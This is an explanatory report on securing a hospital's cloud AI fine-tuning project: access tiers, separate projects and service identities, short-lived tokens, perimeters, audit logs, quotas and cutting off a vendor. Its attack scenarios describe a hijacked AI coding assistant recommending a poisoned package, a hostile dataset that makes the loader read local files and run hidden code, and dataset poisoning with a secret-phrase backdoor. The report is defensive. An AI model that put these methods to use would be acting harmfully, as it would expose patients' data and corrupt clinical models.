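The rating depends on where the hospital sets the boundary of a "system". If data scientists practise on made-up notes in the same project as the real ones, the practice work gets the high rating too. It gets a low rating if it has its own project with no route to the real notes.

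The rating also affects which guidance the hospital can use. NIST (2026) has outlined an "overlay", a set of AI-specific additions to its general catalogue of security controls. The outline is written for a system of moderate impact, so the hospital would have to start from a stronger set of basic controls. The outline covers predictive AI, and NIST plans a separate overlay for generative models like the hospital's. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (the project's name since October 2026), still listed the January outline as the latest draft.

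### Which parts reach the top tier

Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* divides an organisation's systems into three planes. The data and workload plane contains data, models and applications. The management plane contains the tools that deploy and configure them. The control plane, which older Microsoft guidance called Tier 0, is the most protected and contains the identity systems and the controls that enforce access. The notes are the most valuable part of the project, but they belong in the data and workload plane.

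The control plane gets the strongest protection because whoever controls it can usually take everything else. For example, an intruder in the sign-in system can grant themselves access to the notes. Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* prohibits controlling a higher plane from a lower one, so someone who can read the notes should not be able to change the sign-in system.

| Part of the project | Confidentiality / integrity / availability | High-value asset? | Plane |
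|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sign-in system and cloud administrator rights | High / high / high | Yes | Control (top tier) |
| Encryption keys, access policies and network rules | High / high / moderate | Yes | Control (top tier) |
| Software that starts jobs and releases models | High / high / moderate | Yes | Management |
| Patient notes used for training | High / high / low | Yes | Data and workload |
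| Adapter and endpoint | High / high / moderate | Yes | Data and workload |
| Vendor's sample, with names removed | Moderate / moderate / low | No | Data and workload |
| Practice work with made-up notes | Low / low / low | No | Data and workload |

The adapter has a high confidentiality rating because it may have memorised parts of the notes.

An identity's tier depends on what it can do. Microsoft describes privileged identities, including service accounts, as those that can change access controls or system settings, read sensitive data, or switch off protections. Google's Custom Code Service Agent can obtain tokens for other service accounts, which is a control plane power. If the hospital trained its model under this identity, an ordinary training job would hold top-tier rights, even if a narrow token scope stopped it from using them. The hospital could guard every training job as closely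 as its sign-in system, but giving the job an account with fewer rights is easier and safer.

### Separate projects and separate identities

On Google Cloud the project is the main unit of access control, so the hospital uses several:

- a practice project with made-up notes, where data scientists can use any tool they like
- an intake project for datasets from outside
- a training project with the patient notes and newly trained models
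- a serving project with the released model and its endpoint
- an evaluation project with the vendor's sample
- a log project

An attacker who takes over the endpoint is in a project with no training notes and no other team's models. The separation fails if one identity has broad permissions in two projects, so the hospital also has to limit each identity's permissions.

NIST suggests using separate identities for training pipelines, the services that run models and monitoring software, and restricting each service account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. Its draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adds that an organisation should be able to trace each action to the AI system that took it.

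| Identity | What it needs to do | What it must not be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | View settings, and change roles, keys and network rules during an approved period | Read patient notes |
| Data scientist | Use the practice project, propose training code and see test scores | Start jobs or open storage in the training project |
| Job launcher | Start approved code under the processing or training account | Use any other account |
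| Processing job | Read raw notes and write cleaned ones | Change the raw notes or reach the internet |
| Training job | Read one version of the cleaned notes and the base model, and save a new adapter | Overwrite files or register a model |
| Registry pipeline | Check a new adapter, copy it to the serving project and register it | Read patient notes |
| Endpoint | Read the released model | Read any other storage |
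| Discharge software | Send requests to one endpoint | Change the endpoint |
| Platform-created agent | Perform the tasks Google requires, such as fetching container images | Run the hospital's code |
| Outside vendor | Read this week's sample | Reach any other project |

Data scientists cannot start jobs on the real notes because, as Google Cloud warns, permission to do so would effectively give them editor-level access to storage. Instead, they submit code, a colleague reviews it, and the launcher runs it.

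The hospital can only partly limit the platform-created agents. Batch inference and Ray both rely on them, so the hospital uses neither feature with real notes. If it wants to summarize thousands of old cases, it sends them to the endpoint one at a time. Google's main service agent also has to be an administrator of the endpoint's account.

Reviewing training code matters because an intruder may be able to change the code without stealing a cloud credential. At one software company, Mandiant found that an attacker had hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant, which then recommended a package the attacker had poisoned. Once installed, the package stole the developer's GitHub tokens and spread a worm through about 100 internal code repositories. Mandiant advises companies to check packages recommended by AI against known fingerprints and an approved list, and to route downloads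 through an internal store. A reviewer at the hospital might miss malicious code in a package, so the training job also has no internet access.

### Temporary rights and short-lived credentials

Nobody at the hospital holds administrator rights permanently. An administrator who needs to change a role requests the rights for a limited time, such as one hour, and gives a reason. Once a second person approves the request, the system grants the rights and withdraws them when the time ends. Microsoft's *Security Control v3* describes such workflows for Azure, with expiry dates and approval in two or more stages. The hospital would need the equivalent on Google Cloud.

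A thief with one administrator's password can then do little alone. But the thief could wait for an approved hour and hijack the session, and requiring approval doesn't help if the approver accepts every request. Changes made during the hour also remain after it ends, so an intruder could create a new account and use it to return later. Regular reviews of privileged accounts, which Microsoft also recommends, can find such accounts.

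The hospital issues no long-lived keys. Its jobs get access tokens from the metadata service. The vendor's sign-in system produces a signed statement of identity, which Google exchanges for a short-lived token. The draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) recommends that each token specify which service may accept it and what it allows. NIST announced the final version on 15 September 2026 (*News & Updates*). The draft generally leaves issuing and signing tokens to the cloud provider, so the hospital can apply only the limits that Google offers.

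A short-lived token is of little use to someone who finds it in an old file, but an intruder who controls a job can still request new ones.

### Perimeters and encryption keys

A network perimeter around the hospital's projects rejects requests from outside, even those with a valid token, and blocks copying to storage outside the perimeter. One exception lets the vendor read from the evaluation project, but only from the vendor's own network.

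The training project needs the strictest perimeter because a training job can read all 400,000 notes, while the endpoint reads one patient's notes at a time. For the hospital, data theft would therefore have a higher impact during training, although NIST suggests that the impact may be lower during development and training, when ordinary IT controls may prevent theft.

A perimeter does not inspect what a permitted service sends out, so the model could still reveal a memorised note in a draft. Varonis found a gap in Dialogflow, so the hospital should also test its perimeter by trying to send a harmless file out from each kind of job.

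The hospital can disable a customer-managed key to make its stored data unreadable if it suspects an intruder or leaves the platform. Until it does, a thief with an authorised identity can still read the files. The hospital uses separate keys for the notes and the released model, because disabling a shared key to shut an intruder out of the notes could also stop doctors from using the endpoint. The hospital would need confidential computing with attestation to hide data from Google while a job is running.

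### Versions, logs and quotas

Every training run uses a numbered version of the notes, and the hospital stores that version's hash in the log project. Whoever approves a version signs it, as NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends. The registry pipeline rejects any adapter that is not in a weights-only format, and the hospital signs each adapter before release.

If the model starts to behave strangely, the hospital can return to an earlier adapter at once and then look for the version of the notes that caused the problem. Megas and colleagues recommend preparing to respond to an AI incident by reducing what the model can reach, finding the cause in the logs, and restoring an earlier model and perhaps an earlier dataset. But old versions may contain notes that the hospital has promised or been ordered to delete, so it needs to limit how long it keeps those versions.

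The hospital has to switch on some of the logs it needs. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI audit logging information* explains that the platform records changes to settings in a log that customers cannot turn off. Data Access logs record who read or wrote customers' data. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, they are off by default for every service except some parts of BigQuery. Until the hospital enables them for both storage and the AI platform, an intruder could read every note without leaving an entry in these logs.

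Even when they are on, the logs leave gaps. Google Cloud compares the options for recording requests to a model:

| Record | Shows who sent the request | Shows the prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data Access log | Yes, with the network address | No |
| Request metadata log | The service account, when available | No |
| Request-response log | No | Yes, for a sample of requests |

To find out who requested a dangerous draft, the hospital would probably have to match two of these records by time. The request-response log also contains patient data, so it needs the same rating as the notes.

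If several programs share an ordinary API key, the Data Access log lists the same service account for all of them. Requests in the platform's "express mode" produce no Data Access log that the customer can see. The discharge software therefore signs in with its own service identity and keeps its own record of which doctor asked for each draft. The hospital sends all its logs to the log project, where the administrators of the other projects cannot delete them.

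A quota limits how many requests a thief can make with a stolen identity. The hospitals discharge 600 patients a day, and doctors request about three drafts for each, 1,800 in total. Most requests come within ten hours, an average of three a minute. A quota of ten a minute leaves room for busy periods and limits a thief to 14,400 requests a day, eight times normal use. But the thief could use up the quota and leave doctors without drafts, so the hospitals need an alert set well below the limit. The quota also does not protect the notes in storage.

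### A tested way to cut off the vendor

The hospital writes down the steps for disconnecting the vendor and practises them twice a year. Staff remove the vendor's role first because storage checks an identity's rights at every request, so even an unexpired token should stop working. They then end the exchange of the vendor's identity for tokens and delete its exception in the perimeter. During each practice run, the hospital measures how long this takes and checks what else breaks.

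Disconnecting the vendor does not recover what it has already copied, so the contract has to require the vendor to delete each sample after grading it and to report a suspected breach within 24 hours. Mulvaney also requires agency contracts, including those for cloud services, to provide the right to assess high-value assets. The hospital could ask for the same right over the vendor's systems.

### A Viewer looks for a service token

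Suppose an intruder steals the password of a manager who follows the training project's progress, then tries to repeat XM Cyber's attack on Ray. The hospital has given the manager a custom role without the two cluster permissions, as Shparaga and Hasson advise, and the training project has no cluster, so the attack stops before the intruder gets a token.

The attack could still succeed after two ordinary mistakes: an administrator allows a cluster for one urgent experiment, and the manager still has Google's ready-made Viewer role. The intruder could then use the service agent's token to open all 400,000 notes. The perimeter should prevent the intruder from copying the files to an outside bucket, but not from reading them on screen or altering them. The encryption key would not help, because the service agent is authorised to use it. The released adapter would be safe in the serving project.

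None of the hospital's code should run under the service agent, so an alert can go off as soon as the Data Access log shows that agent reading the notes.

In the practice project, where data scientists are free to use Ray, the same attack works and the intruder gets some made-up notes.

### A hostile dataset arrives

A data scientist finds a public dataset of medical conversations that might improve the model. The dataset's author has copied the attack methods used at Hugging Face and designed it to make the loader read local files and then run hidden code.

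The hospital converts the dataset to plain text in the intake project. The job has no stored passwords or internet access, and its account can reach only that dataset. If the loader reads its own files, it finds little of value. If the hidden code runs, it can get the job's token, but the token does not give access to the patient notes. If the code then attacks the machine underneath the container, the hospital relies on Google's isolation.

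NIST also recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as websites check for malicious database queries. Such a check might have caught the code hidden in a template at Hugging Face, but probably not the reference to a local file, which contained no command.

An attacker who only wants to poison the model is much more likely to succeed. A few hundred false conversations in ordinary English would pass through the intake project unchanged, and the model would learn from them. Under NIST's outline, organisations should deploy only models that meet their own quality measures, but a test can miss behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase. The doctor who signs the summary may catch an error, and the hospital can use the numbered versions to remove the dataset later. The hospital's best protection is to leave the dataset out unless it clearly improves the results.

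### A thief has the vendor's credentials

If an intruder breaks into the vendor, there is no long-lived key to the hospital's storage to steal, like the one that exposed Cursor's traces. If the intruder copies a token and uses it from another network, the perimeter rejects the request.

If the intruder works from inside the vendor's systems, the theft succeeds, because they can request new tokens from an approved network. The hospital has limited the loss by putting only 200 notes in the evaluation project each Monday and deleting the previous week's. If the vendor takes three weeks to notice, the intruder could collect 600 notes or more, plus any that the vendor failed to delete. The notes have no names, though some patients may still be identifiable.

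An alert for unusual reading might not help, because the vendor normally reads all 200 notes. The hospital may have to wait for the vendor to report the breach, as Uber did. It can then disconnect the vendor within minutes and identify exactly which notes were at risk.

All three defences depend on the top tier, because an intruder who controlled the shared sign-in system could create approvers, widen roles, open the perimeter and switch off the optional logs. In its guide to Australia's Essential Eight, a national baseline of security measures, Microsoft describes control plane credentials as a particular target for attackers because they give control over high-value assets throughout an organisation.

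### Does this slow research and make the top tier meaningless?

Data scientists could reasonably object to this design. Trying an idea on the notes used to take them ten minutes in a notebook, but now they have to submit code and wait for a colleague. Made-up notes are a limited substitute because real ones contain abbreviations, typing errors and pasted test results that nobody thought to invent, so some faults will appear only in the real run. If the approved route is too slow, people may copy notes to a laptop, which is worse than letting them use a notebook. One of Microsoft's own principles is that security controls must support legitimate work, not obstruct it.

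The hospital can reduce the delay without giving up the main protections. Many experiments change only a few numbers, such as how quickly the model learns, so the launcher can run approved code with new numbers without another review. The launcher must accept only numbers in those fields, since the agents at Hugging Face hid code in a field meant for a number. For work that needs real text, a data scientist can get one day's access to 500 notes with the names removed, in a workspace without internet access. An intruder might steal those 500 notes, but that risk seems reasonable because it keeps the other 399,500 out of notebooks.

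The other part of the objection is that a top tier means little if everything is in it. This is a good argument against labelling the whole project "critical". Approvers who receive fifty requests a day will stop reading them, and staff will protect the sign-in system no more carefully than the made-up notes. When everything is in one project, rating the project by its most sensitive element gives every part that element's rating. The hospital's design puts only the sign-in system, administrator rights, keys, access policies and network rules in the top tier. The federal programme also requires agencies to rank their high-value assets against one another, so even systems with that label do not all get the same priority.

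AI also doesn't need a special tier. When CISA (2026) released joint guidance on AI agents, it named privilege escalation among the risks. The guidance, written by ASD's ACSC (Australia's national cyber security centre) and five other agencies, recommends fitting those risks into an organisation's existing security model. The hospital's AI model is not an agent, but the advice suits it too, because most of its privileged identities are ordinary cloud accounts.

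The design's main weakness may be the work it takes to maintain. Someone has to keep the policies correct for six projects and at least ten kinds of identity, and one careless grant can link two projects. A small hospital may not have the staff for this. NIST lets organisations adopt as many or as few of its overlay's suggestions as they need, so such a hospital has to choose where to start. Megas and colleagues propose putting AI systems' identities and permissions first and incident response plans third. Narrow job accounts are a sensible start, since they would have limited several of the earlier attacks. But third seems too low for incident response plans at a hospital that shares data with a vendor, because all three Fireworks customers had to disconnect at short notice.

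The hospital should record who accepted the risk of anything it leaves out. When a federal agency decides not to fix a problem found in a high-value asset, Mulvaney requires its head to sign a letter explaining why. If the hospital's chief executive had to sign for each exception, such as a Ray cluster in the training project, a data scientist would probably request an exception only when the experiment was worth it.
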